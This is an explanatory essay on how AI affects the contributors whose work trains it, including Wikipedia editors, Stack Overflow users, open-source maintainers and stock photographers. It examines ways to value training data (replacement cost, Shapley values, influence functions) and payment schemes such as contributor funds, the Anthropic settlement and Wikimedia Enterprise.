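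The Foundation began limiting scrapers in spring 2026. It can stop only about 30 per cent of abusive requests, or about 1.5 billion a day, according to a New York Times interview with its chief executive that appears in *Wikipedia is battling for the soul of the internet* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Scrapers account for nearly a third of the heaviest traffic, according to the interview. That is about half the 2025 figure, though the two figures may not measure the same thing.

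Wales expects the next wave of AI traffic to come from ordinary people's computers. Someone who used to look at three or four Wikipedia articles a month may soon look at none, while an AI agent on their laptop reads fifty for them. The Foundation would pay to serve those fifty pages, but the person would not see its requests for donations.

Speakers at Wikimania disagreed about whether AI companies owe Wikipedia anything in return. Chris Albon, who runs machine learning at the Wikimedia Foundation, called Wikipedia a gift and said he wouldn't want to make AI agents contribute in exchange for using it, though he objected to companies overloading the servers. Ilario Valdelli of Wikimedia Switzerland compared Wikipedia to a spring that anyone may drink from, but said that using the water to cool a data centre is a different matter.

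### Questions on programming forums

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, volunteers answer questions that other people post. Members vote on the answers, and the votes add up to a public score called reputation. Programmers can show this score to employers or clients, so for many contributors, answering questions is partly tied to earning a living. They can build up a score only if other people keep asking questions.

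People have been asking far fewer questions on Stack Overflow. Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs compared the site with similar ones whose users had limited access to ChatGPT. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that ChatGPT reduced activity on Stack Overflow by about 25 per cent within six months. Research reviewed in *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) found that the largest drops were in the most widely used programming languages, and that newer users left while more experienced ones stayed.

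*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looked at which questions had disappeared, using a language model to grade the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT's release, about 33 per cent of the questions were basic. Three years later, fewer than 7 per cent were, and the share of advanced questions had risen from 15 to about 54 per cent. The number of advanced questions would still have fallen if the total number of questions fell by more than about 72 per cent.

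The fall has been bigger on at least one smaller site. On Ethereum Stack Exchange, where developers discuss the Ethereum blockchain, questions fell from 8,316 in 2022 to 873 in 2025, and the median wait for a first answer rose from 3.35 to 12.83 hours (*What Ethereum Developers Ask For, and Whether They Get It* (2026)). But the site was losing its experts before ChatGPT arrived. Members with at least 10,000 reputation points wrote 53.5 per cent of accepted answers in 2020 and only 10.9 per cent in 2022. A fall in Ethereum development could also explain some of the drop in questions.

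Not every forum has shrunk. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compares communities where people ask for information with other Reddit communities over the six months after ChatGPT's launch. The results rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. Six months is a short period, and early chatbots were much weaker than today's. Still, the Stack Overflow figures shouldn't be applied to forums in general. People may go to Reddit partly for company or other people's opinions, and a chatbot is a worse substitute for those than for help fixing code.

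New contributors lose more than established ones. A student who hoped to build a reputation by answering easy questions now has far fewer to answer, while an expert keeps their existing score and can still answer the harder questions. The studies count questions rather than jobs, so the effect on income is unknown, though it is probably small for most people because employers have other ways to judge a programmer.

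### Open-source developers

Coding assistants use open-source software constantly. In vibe coding, someone describes the program they want, and an AI agent picks open-source packages and writes the program. The person may never find out which packages the program uses, let alone read their documentation, report a bug or thank the developers.

How much it matters to open-source developers that fewer people visit their documentation depends on how they make a living. Volunteers earn nothing directly from their projects and, like Wikipedia editors, mainly lose attention and new people to help with the work. Some also use a well-known project to get hired or win consulting work, so they are closer to forum contributors. Developers whose employers pay them to work on open-source software lose little, because their salaries don't depend on visits. They may have other reasons to worry about AI,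 but those apply to programmers in general.

The most exposed contributors are maintainers who give their software away and sell something alongside it, such as add-ons, a hosted version or support. Many find customers through their free documentation. The best-known case is Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Koren and colleagues quote its creator, Adam Wathan, as saying in 2026 that visits to the documentation had fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023, although the toolkit was more popular than ever. He also said revenue was down by close to 80 per cent.

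Lost visits can't explain all of that. If visits had fallen by 40 per cent with spending per visit unchanged, revenue would have fallen by 40 per cent. It fell by twice that, so revenue per visit dropped to about a third of its earlier level. The visitors who left may have been the most likely to buy, or people may no longer want to buy ready-made designs when an assistant can produce something similar for almost nothing. In the second case, bringing the visitors back wouldn't restore the sales.

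Koren and colleagues built an economic model of what could happen if many projects went the same way. In their model, a developer bears the cost of writing a package, finds out how good it is, and then decides whether to bear a further cost to publish it. The developer earns something for each user who deals with the published package directly. AI makes packages cheaper to write and use, which encourages publishing, but it also reduces the number of direct users.

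Suppose a developer's package costs $15,000 to write and publish and attracts 10,000 users, each worth $2 to her on average. She earns $20,000, so publishing is profitable. AI tools then cut her costs to $10,000. If 40 per cent of her users switch to an AI agent, she still earns $12,000 from the others and publishes. If 60 per cent switch, she earns $8,000 and doesn't publish.

In Koren and colleagues' model, when users switch readily to AI as it improves, developers publish fewer packages, average quality falls and people end up worse off overall, despite the better tools. To avoid a large decline, developers would have to keep earning almost as much per user as they do now. But if only professional developers use AI, and the people who use the finished software still deal with its makers directly, developers publish more packages and better ones.

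The pessimistic result assumes that developers earn money only through direct contact with users, but much of the money in open source comes in other ways. Koren and colleagues report that large enterprises accounted for more than 69 per cent of the market for open-source services in 2022. A bank that pays for a support contract is unlikely to cancel it because its programmers read the documentation less. Most projects also had little attention to lose, since only about one GitHub repository in twelve has ever received a star, the site's equivalent of a "like". Output showed no sign of collapse by the end of 2024, when developers who had adopted AI were contributing slightly more code than before.

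The Tailwind case probably applies to other small companies that sell extras to people who read their free documentation. There may not be many such companies, but a lot of other software can depend on a single popular package.

### Which losses a payment could repair

| Contributor | Main loss | Could paying them repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Occasional Wikipedia editor | Readers, credit and successors | No |
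| Forum contributor | Questions to answer, and some help in finding work | Only the part that affects income |
| Volunteer open-source developer | Attention and new helpers | Mostly no |
| Employed open-source developer | Little, as long as the job lasts | Little to repair |
| Maintainer who sells add-ons or support | Sales | Yes |

Money can directly replace a maintainer's lost sales. Working out whom to pay should also be easier for software packages than for pictures. An agent that adds a package to a program has to name it, so an AI company could in principle count how often its agents choose each one, whereas it is hard to tell which drawings shaped a generated image.

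If AI companies paid Wikipedia $10 million and the Foundation divided it equally among the 273,000 people who edit each month, each would receive about $37. The money would not bring them more readers or give Hussain more colleagues to ask about a citation. If the Foundation kept the $10 million, it would cover nearly 5 per cent of its $208.6 million budget, which pays for the servers that crawlers are straining. The Foundation also plans to build tools that help readers start editing, and money could speed that up. *Mining the commons* argues that heavy users of shared resources should provide this kind of support by committing to long-term funding through paid access and usage-based levies.

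Hiring people to write the articles that volunteers no longer write would not help those who wrote the existing ones, and it might put off some of the remaining volunteers.

AI companies could repair part of the loss without paying anyone, by showing users the source of an answer and letting them correct it. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, suggested at Wikimania that when an AI agent finds two conflicting sources, it should show the user the conflict and invite them to help resolve it. Some of those users might become editors.

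## What contributors' work is worth to an AI model

Suppose a developer trains an image generator on 200 pictures by an illustrator who charges $300 for a commission, along with hundreds of millions of pictures by other people. Paying her to draw 200 new pictures would cost $60,000. Leaving hers out would make the generator worse, but not noticeably. If the developer wanted a licence for the existing 200, it might offer her a dollar a picture, or $200.

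These figures come from three measures that people often confuse. Replacement cost is what it would cost to pay people to produce the same data again. Added value is how much the data improves the model. Market price is what buyers pay for the data.

### Replacement cost

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, estimated what it would cost to pay people to write the training text of 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024. Developers often disclose how much text they used but seldom what was in it, so Kandpal and Raffel counted words and ignored quality. They assumed people would write 30 words a minute, which leaves almost no time to think, and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries.

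Suppose a model is trained on 15 trillion tokens. A token is a word or part of a word and averages about 0.75 words, so the training text is 11.25 trillion words long. Someone writing 30 words a minute produces 1,800 an hour, so writing the whole text would take 6.25 billion hours. At $4 an hour, the labor would cost $25 billion.

Kandpal and Raffel estimated that writing a model's training data would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as its training run, including computer hardware, energy and, for some models, staff. The multiple was about 300 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and, well outside that range, about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's training run was unusually cheap, which raises the multiple even if the text would cost no more to write.

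The estimate deliberately assumes low wages and fast writing. The same method gives $85,560 for the 40 million words of the Encyclopaedia Britannica, but the fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing, or about 80 cents a word. At that rate, the 11.25 trillion words in the illustration would cost $9 trillion.

Even the low estimates would be hard for most companies to pay. Kandpal and Raffel found that the data would cost eight of the ten organisations they looked at more than a tenth of their annual revenue, and three of them more than all of it. They therefore suggest royalties, which would give contributors a percentage of what the model earns over time.

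### Why replacement cost is a poor guide to price

The hours spent on a text don't determine what it is worth to a buyer. A developer facing a $25 billion bill for training text would buy less of it. Kandpal and Raffel cite research that found little loss in quality when a model trained on the same data four times, so the developer might commission a quarter of the words for about $6 billion. It also wouldn't commission spam, even though a price based on word count would be the same for a page of spam as for an encyclopaedia article of the same length.

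People also wrote most of this text for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. A newspaper paid its reporter to inform readers, and a forum member answered a question to help a stranger. The writer may still deserve something when a company finds a new use for the work, but the hours spent on it don't determine how much.

Many developers use the same text. If 20 developers each paid the full $25 billion for largely the same web pages, the writers would be paid for their time 20 times over. If the developers split the cost, each would owe $1.25 billion. Kandpal and Raffel compare the full cost with one company's revenue at a time, which makes payment look less affordable than it might be.

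They also raise an objection to their own position. A software engineer reads a blog post about a programming language, makes her company's products faster and wins a promotion, yet few people would say she owes the blogger money. By the same reasoning, a company that trains a model on public text owes the writers nothing either. But the engineer is one reader, whereas an AI company sells what its model learned to millions of people, some of whom would otherwise have read the blog. The hours the blogger spent on the post don't support either side.

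Replacement cost is a better guide to the price of commissioned work than of existing text, because developers have to pay for people's time when they commission work. Kandpal and Raffel accept that developers may owe less to people who released their existing text under an open licence.

Paying by the hour would also do little for the casual Wikipedia editor. A dozen corrections of ten words each take four minutes to type, which at $4 an hour comes to 27 cents. The method leaves out the time spent checking the facts, which probably took longer than the typing.

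### Added value: leave-one-out and the Shapley value

The value a contributor's work adds is the difference in quality between a model trained with it and one trained without it. The simplest way to measure this is leave-one-out, in which the developer trains one model on all the data and another on everything except that work, then records how much worse the second model is.

Suppose a model earns $100 from the work of two encyclopaedia editors and an illustrator. The editors have covered the same subjects equally well, so either editor's articles add $60, and adding the other's contributes nothing more. The illustrator's drawings add $40.

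If the developer leaves out editor A, it still has editor B's articles and the model still earns $100, so A's leave-one-out value is zero. The same is true of B. Without the illustrator the model earns $60, so her value is $40. Under this rule the developer pays out only $40 of the $100, and the editors get nothing even though their articles bring in $60.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, gives each contributor the average amount they add over all orders in which contributors could join. Three people can join in six orders:

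| Order of joining | Editor A adds | Editor B adds | Illustrator adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, illustrator | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| A, illustrator, B | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| B, A, illustrator | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| B, illustrator, A | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| Illustrator, A, B | $60 | $0 | $40 |
| Illustrator, B, A | $0 | $60 | $40 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **$30** | **$30** | **$40** |

Let v(S) be what the model earns when trained on the work of a group S. Contributor i receives the average of v(S with i) − v(S) over all the orders in which contributors could join, where S is the group that joined before i.

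The Shapley value divides up the whole amount. It pays equal amounts to people who contribute equally and nothing to people who contribute nothing. If a model has two products, a person's share of the combined amount is the sum of their shares from each. No other rule has all four properties, so researchers who want a fair division often use it.

Contributors can also cheat. If editor A posts the same articles again under a second name, the model appears to have three interchangeable editors, each worth $20. A collects $40 and B's share falls to $20, though nobody has written anything new.

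### A proposal to share revenue by Shapley value

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *An Economic Solution to Copyright Challenges of Generative AI*, propose dividing the money from each generated picture or text among copyright owners. Suppose a user pays a dollar for a picture. The developer takes versions of the model trained on different combinations of owners' work and calculates how likely each version is to produce that picture. Owners whose work makes the picture more likely get higher scores, called Shapley values, and split the dollar in proportion to those scores. Owners with negative scores receive nothing.

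To test the idea, researchers trained an image model on a large collection of paintings that included none by Van Gogh, Monet, Picasso or Rembrandt, then trained it further on different combinations of the four. The largest share generally went to the painter whose style the generated picture resembled.

They ran a similar test on five collections of text, including Wikipedia. When the target was a medical abstract, two collections of medical papers had the highest values, Wikipedia had a small positive value and the proceedings of the European Parliament had a negative one. When the target was a set of maths problems, only Wikipedia helped noticeably. Under this scheme, Wikipedia's earnings would depend on what users asked the model to do.

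In Wang and colleagues' scheme, the shares always add up to the full amount, so copyright owners would divide the money for a logo even if it owed little to any of them. Wang and colleagues asked for logos for Coca-Cola and DHL from a model whose four copyright owners were Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google. The four received nearly equal shares, which is less convincing evidence that the scheme avoids lopsided payments than Wang and colleagues suggest. A working scheme would need some way to pay out less when nobody's work mattered much.

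The developer also has a claim to part of the revenue. Wang and colleagues suggest treating it as one more contributor, without which the others' work earns nothing. In the example above, the developer joins after at least one editor in two-thirds of the possible orders, so it gets $40 of the $60 from the articles. It joins after the illustrator in half of them, so it gets $20 of her $40. Its share is therefore $60, and the other three contributors divide the remaining $40.

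The developer gets a larger share here because the editors duplicate each other's work. If they had covered different subjects and added $30 each, the developer would have received $50. If 1,000 interchangeable editors had written the articles and the model used nothing else, the developer would receive all but about 6 cents of the $60.

### What it costs to compute

An exact calculation needs a separately trained model for each combination of owners. Four owners can form 16 combinations, counting the empty one, and 20 can form more than a million. Wang and colleagues expect their scheme to work best with a handful of owners, each with enough data to make a clear difference. A small owner's share would be tiny, and it would be unreliable because two training runs on identical data never turn out quite the same. Wikipedia as a whole could take part, but an individual editor could not, nor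 could most illustrators unless they pooled their pictures.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) reduces the computation by sampling 64 random orders instead of using all of them, and by training stand-in models in place of the real one. *Local Shapley* (2026) reduces it by considering only the training examples relevant to a particular prediction.

In *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024) warn that a stand-in model may not reflect what the data did for the real one. Their method needs only the real training run. A model learns in many small steps, each using a small batch of examples. At each step, the method estimates how much each example in the batch improved or worsened the model's performance on chosen test text. The sum of an example's effects over all the steps is its approximate Shapley value. Training with the fastest version of the method takes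 about as long as ordinary training.

In a test on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, about 16 per cent of the training text had a negative value, even though its compilers had already filtered it several times. A replacement-cost calculation would pay for that text at the full rate. Training text also received substantial credit when the test passage was a complete rewrite on the same topic. A scheme that paid by contribution would therefore reach writers whose sentences the model never repeats, and who might find it hard to show infringement.

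According to *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024), the method requires the developer to have the test text before training starts. Whoever chooses that text largely decides who gets paid, since medical questions would favour medical journals and maths questions might favour Wikipedia. The calculation also requires access to the training run, so contributors would have to trust the developer's figures.

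### Attribution methods in 2026

Other methods start from the finished model and try to trace a particular answer back to the examples behind it. The best-known are influence functions, which estimate how the answer would change if one training example had counted for slightly less. They avoid retraining, and software such as *dattri-LLM* (2026) is now available for using them on large models. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates only weakly matched the actual effects of removing examples or changing their weight.

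In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested these methods on things a language model can learn, such as a point of grammar or the fact that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each one, they trained one model on text that included the sentences teaching it and another on the same text without them. Where only the first model had learned the point, they checked whether influence functions could identify the sentences responsible.

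Each method was judged by the ten sentences it ranked as most influential. For phrases like "there are few cars", up to 86 per cent of those sentences contained the right grammar. For words like "himself", the figure was only 30 per cent, while an ordinary keyword search got every one right. For facts, no method did better than 35 per cent.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that the errors on facts could lead to unfair compensation. In the model trained on Wikipedia, about two-thirds of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one of the two things that the fact connected, such as Paris but not France. Only 19 per cent mentioned both. An editor who wrote that Paris is the capital of France would often lose the credit to people who had only mentioned Paris. Some of those people may deserve a little of it, because models learn partly from how often a name appears. The researchers don't know whether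 their results hold at larger scales. Their largest model used 5.6 billion tokens, less than a two-thousandth of the 15 trillion in the earlier illustration.

Researchers also disagree about what attribution is for. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution methods should be judged by whether they help developers make decisions about training. A method can do that and still be too inaccurate for dividing money, because a developer choosing between large collections can tolerate errors about individual authors.

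*A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* describes simpler bases for payment. One is similarity, where creators are paid when an output closely resembles their work. This would suit an illustrator whose style people imitate, although a resemblance doesn't prove that the model learned from her. Another is use, where everyone whose work was in the training data receives the same credit or a flat fee, however much their work helped. Paying for use is the cheapest to run, but it requires developers to disclose what they trained on, and most don't. The paper's example combines the two, with a licence fee for all training data and small extra payments when a writing assistant suggests something close to a rare element of an author's story.

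### What buyers pay

A developer that signs a contract for data presumably thinks the data is worth the money, but the price is an imperfect measure of the data's value to the model. The price also reflects protection from lawsuits and how badly each side needs a deal.

Suppose either of two photo archives would add $300,000 to the value of a model compared with using free pictures. The developer has already scraped both. One belongs to an agency with a good legal team, and the developer sees a one-in-ten chance of having to pay it $20 million. The other belongs to hobbyists who would never sue. The developer would pay the agency up to $2.3 million for a licence that also settled its claims. It would pay the hobbyists nothing, because it already has their pictures.

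Even for the agency, $2.3 million is only the most the developer would pay. The agency has already collected the photographs, so almost any fee leaves it better off than no deal. It may get close to the maximum if it has other buyers and can wait, but it might settle for a tenth of that if it needs cash this month. So an outsider could not work out from the final price how useful the pictures were.

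The price paid for a work can be well above or below the cost of replacing it. Kandpal and Raffel's method puts that cost at $150 for a 70,000-word novel, while HarperCollins offered some of its authors $2,500 a title. Most novelists would want far more than $2,500 to write a new book.

More accurate measurement of contributions wouldn't necessarily raise their price. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* argues that reliable valuation would make contributions easier to compare but wouldn't change the imbalance of power, because a developer that can do without a licence has little reason to pay for one. In the marketplace that Luo and colleagues model, accurate measurement can even hurt weaker creators. If AI has taken all of a creator's sales and her pictures contribute little to the AI model, an equal split of the AI revenue keeps her on the platform,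 but a split based on contribution may leave her with too little to stay.

### Estimates for volunteers' work

Volunteers' work usually has no market price, so researchers have tried other ways to value it. Band and Gerafi (2013), in *Wikipedia's Economic Value*, gathered several estimates for Wikipedia, which then had 22 million articles in all languages:

| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Paying freelancers $300 an article to write it again | $6.6 billion, once |
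| Paying full-time writers to keep it up to date | $630 million a year |
| Market value if it sold advertising or subscriptions | About $9 billion to $340 billion |
| Value of its answers to readers, priced like questions to a librarian | $54 billion to $1.08 trillion a year |

The range in the last row comes almost entirely from the price per question, which is $2.25 in a study of Texas public libraries and $45 in an estimate from medical libraries. Band and Gerafi think Wikipedia's answers are closer in value to those of a public library.

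In a later study, which The Signpost described in March 2020, researchers asked people whether they would give up Wikipedia for various sums of money. The median value was $150, and the researchers put the benefit to Americans at about $50 billion a year, or roughly $150 for every person in the country, including those who never look at Wikipedia.

Two estimates can differ by a factor of more than 100 even when both use replacement cost. The copy of English Wikipedia that Sindlinger and colleagues used had 4.8 billion tokens, or about 3.6 billion words. At the wage and writing speed Kandpal and Raffel use, it would cost less than $8 million to write. At Band and Gerafi's $300 an article, the 4.3 million English articles of 2013 would cost about $1.3 billion.

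Volunteer moderators on Reddit write little of the site's text but decide which posts stay up. In *Measuring the Monetary Value of Online Volunteer Work*, Li, Hecht and Chancellor (2022) collected private activity logs from 126 communities and used the gaps between logged actions to estimate how long each one took. They estimated that moderators across the whole site worked at least 466 hours a day in 2020. At $20 an hour, the median rate that American moderators asked for on a freelancing site, this came to $3.4 million a year, or about 3 per cent of Reddit's 2019 revenue.

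The $3.4 million estimate is a lower bound, because the logs leave out discussions between moderators and messages to members. Moderators in the Philippines asked for a median of $6 an hour, which would cut the total to about $1 million. Spread over the roughly 21,500 active moderators, $3.4 million is about $158 each, and most would get much less, since the busiest tenth in the sample did 68 per cent of the work.

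In estimates published in January 2024, Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou of Harvard Business School and the University of Toronto valued open-source software at $4.15 billion on the supply side and $8.8 trillion on the demand side, according to the technology news site The Stack. The Open Logistics Foundation explains that the supply-side figure is the cost of rewriting the most widely used programs once, and the demand-side figure is what companies would spend if each had to buy or build its own. *The supply and demand side economic value of open source software* (2024) gives a range of $2.6 trillion to $13.2 trillion for the demand-side estimates.

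According to the same post, about 3,000 programmers created more than 93 per cent of the supply-side value. That averages about $1.3 million each for work done over many years, so paying the people behind the most important packages looks much more manageable than paying everyone who has ever edited Wikipedia. Using the demand-side value, each programmer would get nearly $3 billion. No company would pay that, because that figure counts the benefit again for every firm that uses the same program.

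None of these estimates measures what the work is worth to an AI model. A model may learn very little from a package of a few code files that thousands of banks rely on, and a lot from a rarely read article in a small language.

### One person's share and the value of the whole

The most common objection to paying contributors is that one person's data is worth almost nothing. If a developer earned $10 billion a year and split a tenth of it by word count among the people who wrote its 11.25 trillion words of training text, it would owe about 9 cents for every 1,000 words. Someone who had blogged a million words would receive about $89 a year, and the Wikipedia editor with 120 words would receive about a cent, which is less than it costs to send the money. Leave-one-out gives an even smaller value, because the effect of removing one blog is too small to distinguish from the random variation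 between training runs.

The reply is that all the data together is worth a great deal, since there would be no model without it. Williams argues that training material accounts for most of a model's value. He contrasts the trillions of dollars in revenue that AI companies hope for with the low billions that have gone to the people who made the material. But he relies on Kandpal and Raffel's comparison, which shows that the text would cost more to produce than the training run, not how much of the model's value comes from the text. The chips and the engineers are also indispensable, so cost alone can't determine how to divide the proceeds.

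The objection and the reply are both arithmetically correct, and they differ mainly in whether people are counted separately or together. In the earlier example, 1,000 interchangeable editors and a developer earned $60, and the editors' combined Shapley value was about 6 cents. If the editors formed a single body that supplied all the articles or none, the body and the developer would need each other equally, so each would receive $30, even though the articles and the rule would be the same.

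This is a strong argument for contributors to negotiate as a group, but it only helps a group that can withhold its work. Wikipedia's editors can't, so they could claim the $30 as a fair share but couldn't force anyone to pay it.

Some illustrators have a strong claim to payment even on their own. A student fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on 32 of Hollie Mengert's drawings. Under leave-one-out, which values work by how much worse a model performs without it, her drawings would get credit for almost everything the fine-tuning added.

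## How payments are made and who receives them

AI companies already pay for some of the work they train on. They mostly pay organisations that hold a lot of it, such as image libraries, publishers, forums and the Wikimedia Foundation. What contributors receive depends on how much those organisations pass on, and to whom.

### Contributor funds

Shutterstock sells AI developers sets of pictures, videos and music, with their keywords and descriptions, for use only in training. It pays contributors through its Contributor Fund. According to Shutterstock, contributors receive an average of 20 per cent of what it earns from licensing these sets, and each person's share depends on how much of their work is in them. Contributors have been able to opt out of future sets since January 2023, about a year and a half after Shutterstock launched the product.

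Suppose a developer pays $1 million for a set of 10 million pictures, and the contributors share $200,000 of it. That is 2 cents a picture, so an illustrator with 200 pictures in the set gets $4.

The reported payments are smaller still. PetaPixel's *Shutterstock May Have Paid Out Over $4 Million* (2023) reports that Robert Kneschke, the photographer who sued LAION, calculated a median payment of $0.0069 a picture. He multiplied this by all 615 million pictures in the library to estimate a total of $4.24 million. The estimate is rough, because it assumes that every picture was in a set, and a median can't be scaled up reliably. PhotographyTalk's *The Shutterstock FTC Settlement Is the Smaller Scandal* gives an average of $0.0078 a picture, or about $78 for 10,000. At that rate the illustrator would get $1.56 for her 200 pictures and would need nearly 4 million to make $30,000.

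Contributors can't easily check these sums. The company keeps a record of which pictures went into which set, but a contributor's account shows only the money.

The fund is unlikely to have grown much since. Shutterstock (2026) reported revenue of $199.2 million for the first quarter of the year, of which $178.1 million came from ordinary content sales. The remaining $21.1 million came from data licences, distribution and services. Even if it had all come from data licences, the fund's 20 per cent share would be about $4.2 million. Content revenue fell by $24.8 million from a year earlier. If contributors also get about a fifth of that revenue, the fall cost them about $5 million in the quarter, more than the fund could have paid them.

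Adobe uses a different formula. It paid its fourth annual Firefly bonus on 17 September 2026, and says the amount depends on the work it considered for training in the year to 2 June and on how many licences that work sold in that period. The bonus is discretionary, and Adobe will not say whether it will pay another. It doesn't publish typical amounts, but it lowered the minimum withdrawal from $25 to $1 for three months for bonus recipients, so some payments were presumably very small.

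The two formulas favour different people. An illustrator might have 200 pictures that customers license often, and a hobbyist 2,000 harbour photographs that nobody buys. If both portfolios are in a Shutterstock set, the hobbyist gets about ten times as much as the illustrator. Adobe's formula counts licences, which favours the illustrator, but her bonus shrinks if image generators take her customers. Adobe also counts AI-generated pictures, so people who upload them can qualify for a bonus meant for those whose work trained an image generator.

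Neither fund pays for openly shared work. Adobe trained its first commercial Firefly model on its own stock library and on openly licensed and out-of-copyright pictures, but only the stock contributors get a bonus.

Other agencies disclose less. Getty Images agreed in June 2026 to put licensed photographs in ChatGPT. According to PhotoWorkout's *Stock Photography*, Getty has not said what the photographers will receive.

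### The Anthropic settlement

Writers whose books Anthropic downloaded from two pirate libraries are getting far more than stock photographers. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion after a judge found that the downloading was not fair use, and another judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. According to the Authors Guild's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement*, the first instalment is $2,203.56 a book, about 70 per cent of the total, with payments starting in the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 28 November that the money was reaching authors. The rest is due after Anthropic makes its last payment into the fund, which it must do within 30 days of its stock-market listing in mid-November.

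Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) shows the calculation of the payment for each book. Lawyers' fees, expenses, an administrative reserve and small awards to the three authors who sued come to $122.5 million, or about 8 per cent of the $1.5 billion settlement. Dividing the remaining $1,377.5 million equally among the 440,490 books that people claimed gives $3,127 each. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million in fees, and the judge allowed $101.6 million.

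The eligibility rules excluded far more people than the fees did. A book had to have a standard publishing number and be registered with the US Copyright Office within five years of publication. It also had to be registered either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million files, some of them duplicates, but only 482,460 books met the conditions.

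Most authors get half of the $3,127. If a publisher still holds the rights, the usual split for trade and university press books is 50/50. Authors who published their own books or got their rights back keep the full amount. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so its half, at $1,500 a title, is worth about $21 million. Textbooks have no standard split because their contracts vary. Macmillan has moved its allocation for educational works to 50 per cent, according to *Macmillan Adjusts Anthropic Settlement Allocation to 50 Percent for Educational Works*, a notice from TAA, an association of textbook authors.

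Writer Beware quotes an author who had five affected books with one publisher, which had registered only two of them. The author and the publisher will each get about $3,000 in total for those two. The author lost about $4,500 because the publisher had not registered the other three. Macmillan has offered to compensate its authors for such mistakes.

*Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) described trouble with the paperwork in September. If the people claiming a book disagree about how to split the payment, they have to wait. If they can't settle it, a court-appointed arbiter decides. By early September, two groups of lawyers had appealed over fees, and an author had tried to appeal, partly over the exclusion of unregistered books. Payments have started despite the appeals.

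The settlement covers only downloading and copying up to 25 August 2025, so authors can still sue over anything Anthropic did later and over what its models produce. Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) also reports Anthropic's statement that none of the pirated files went into the training data of any model it has sold. If that is right, the largest sum any AI company has paid to authors was for downloading and copying files, not for training models on them.

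A settlement like this can't help Wikipedia's editors, because downloading an article that anyone may copy isn't piracy, whatever the company does with it afterwards.

It also pays per book, regardless of need. A novelist with 20 eligible titles under contract will receive about $31,000, a good part of a year's income for many writers. A retired professor who published one monograph will get about $1,560, less than the $2,500 HarperCollins offered some of its authors for a licence. Neither can expect another payment next year. Illustrators who only painted a book's cover will usually get nothing, because they don't own rights in the book itself.

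### What forum users get

Reddit reported in the filing for its 2024 stock-market listing that its data-licensing contracts were worth $203 million in total over two to three years. Google is among the buyers, and OpenAI signed a separate deal a few months later. The people who wrote the posts get none of this money. Reddit's terms give it the right to license what users post, and Luo and colleagues cite Reddit and Meta as platforms that require users to grant training rights in order to take part.

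Dividing the money equally would do little for most users. Reddit had about 73 million daily users when it filed, so the $203 million comes to $2.78 each over the life of the contracts. Reddit also reported more than 60,000 volunteer moderators active each day. If it paid only them, each would get about $3,400.

Stack Overflow's users publish their answers under an open licence like Wikipedia's, so AI companies can copy them even without a deal. In 2024 the company signed deals with Google and OpenAI to supply the answers through a maintained feed, for undisclosed sums. The OpenAI deal promises credit and links back to the site. Some members deleted or defaced their old answers in protest. The site restored the answers and suspended several of those members.

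### Selling delivery of a free encyclopaedia

Like Stack Overflow, Wikimedia Enterprise charges for delivering text that anyone may copy, but it does so for a charity. It sells quick access to Wikipedia in three forms. Customers can request the latest version of an article, download each language edition as a file updated hourly, or receive a stream of edits as they happen. They also get guarantees of speed and reliability, and a free tier serves lighter users.

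Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia 25th Anniversary Enterprise Partners Announcement* (2026) named Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and Perplexity as customers for the first time. Google and several smaller companies, such as the search engine Ecosia, were already customers. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, but they may still be customers, because the Wikimedia Foundation lets customers stay anonymous.

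Wikimedia Enterprise brought in $8.3 million in the year to June 2025, up from $3.4 million the year before, according to its annual report. It cost $4.4 million to run and made a profit of about $3.9 million, which covered the losses of its first years. It had 13 customers on the paid tier, some of them on trial or contributing in kind, so revenue averaged less than $640,000 per customer, a small sum for companies of Google's size. The report doesn't cover most of the customers announced in January.

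| Wikimedia Enterprise, year to June 2025 | |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $8.3 million |
| Share of the Foundation's revenue | 4% |
| Profit | $3.9 million |
| Most it may ever contribute to the Foundation's revenue | 30% |

The Foundation set the 30 per cent limit so that most of its money would still come from small donors. A charity that depended on AI companies' fees might hesitate to criticise them or restrict their crawlers.

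Editors receive nothing for several reasons. Customers pay for delivery, which the Foundation's staff provide. The Foundation doesn't own the text, so it has no royalties to collect for the editors. The profit is also small, at about $14 each for the whole year if divided equally among the 273,000 people who edit in a month, before the cost of identifying them. Many editors use pseudonyms, which they would have to give up to be paid.

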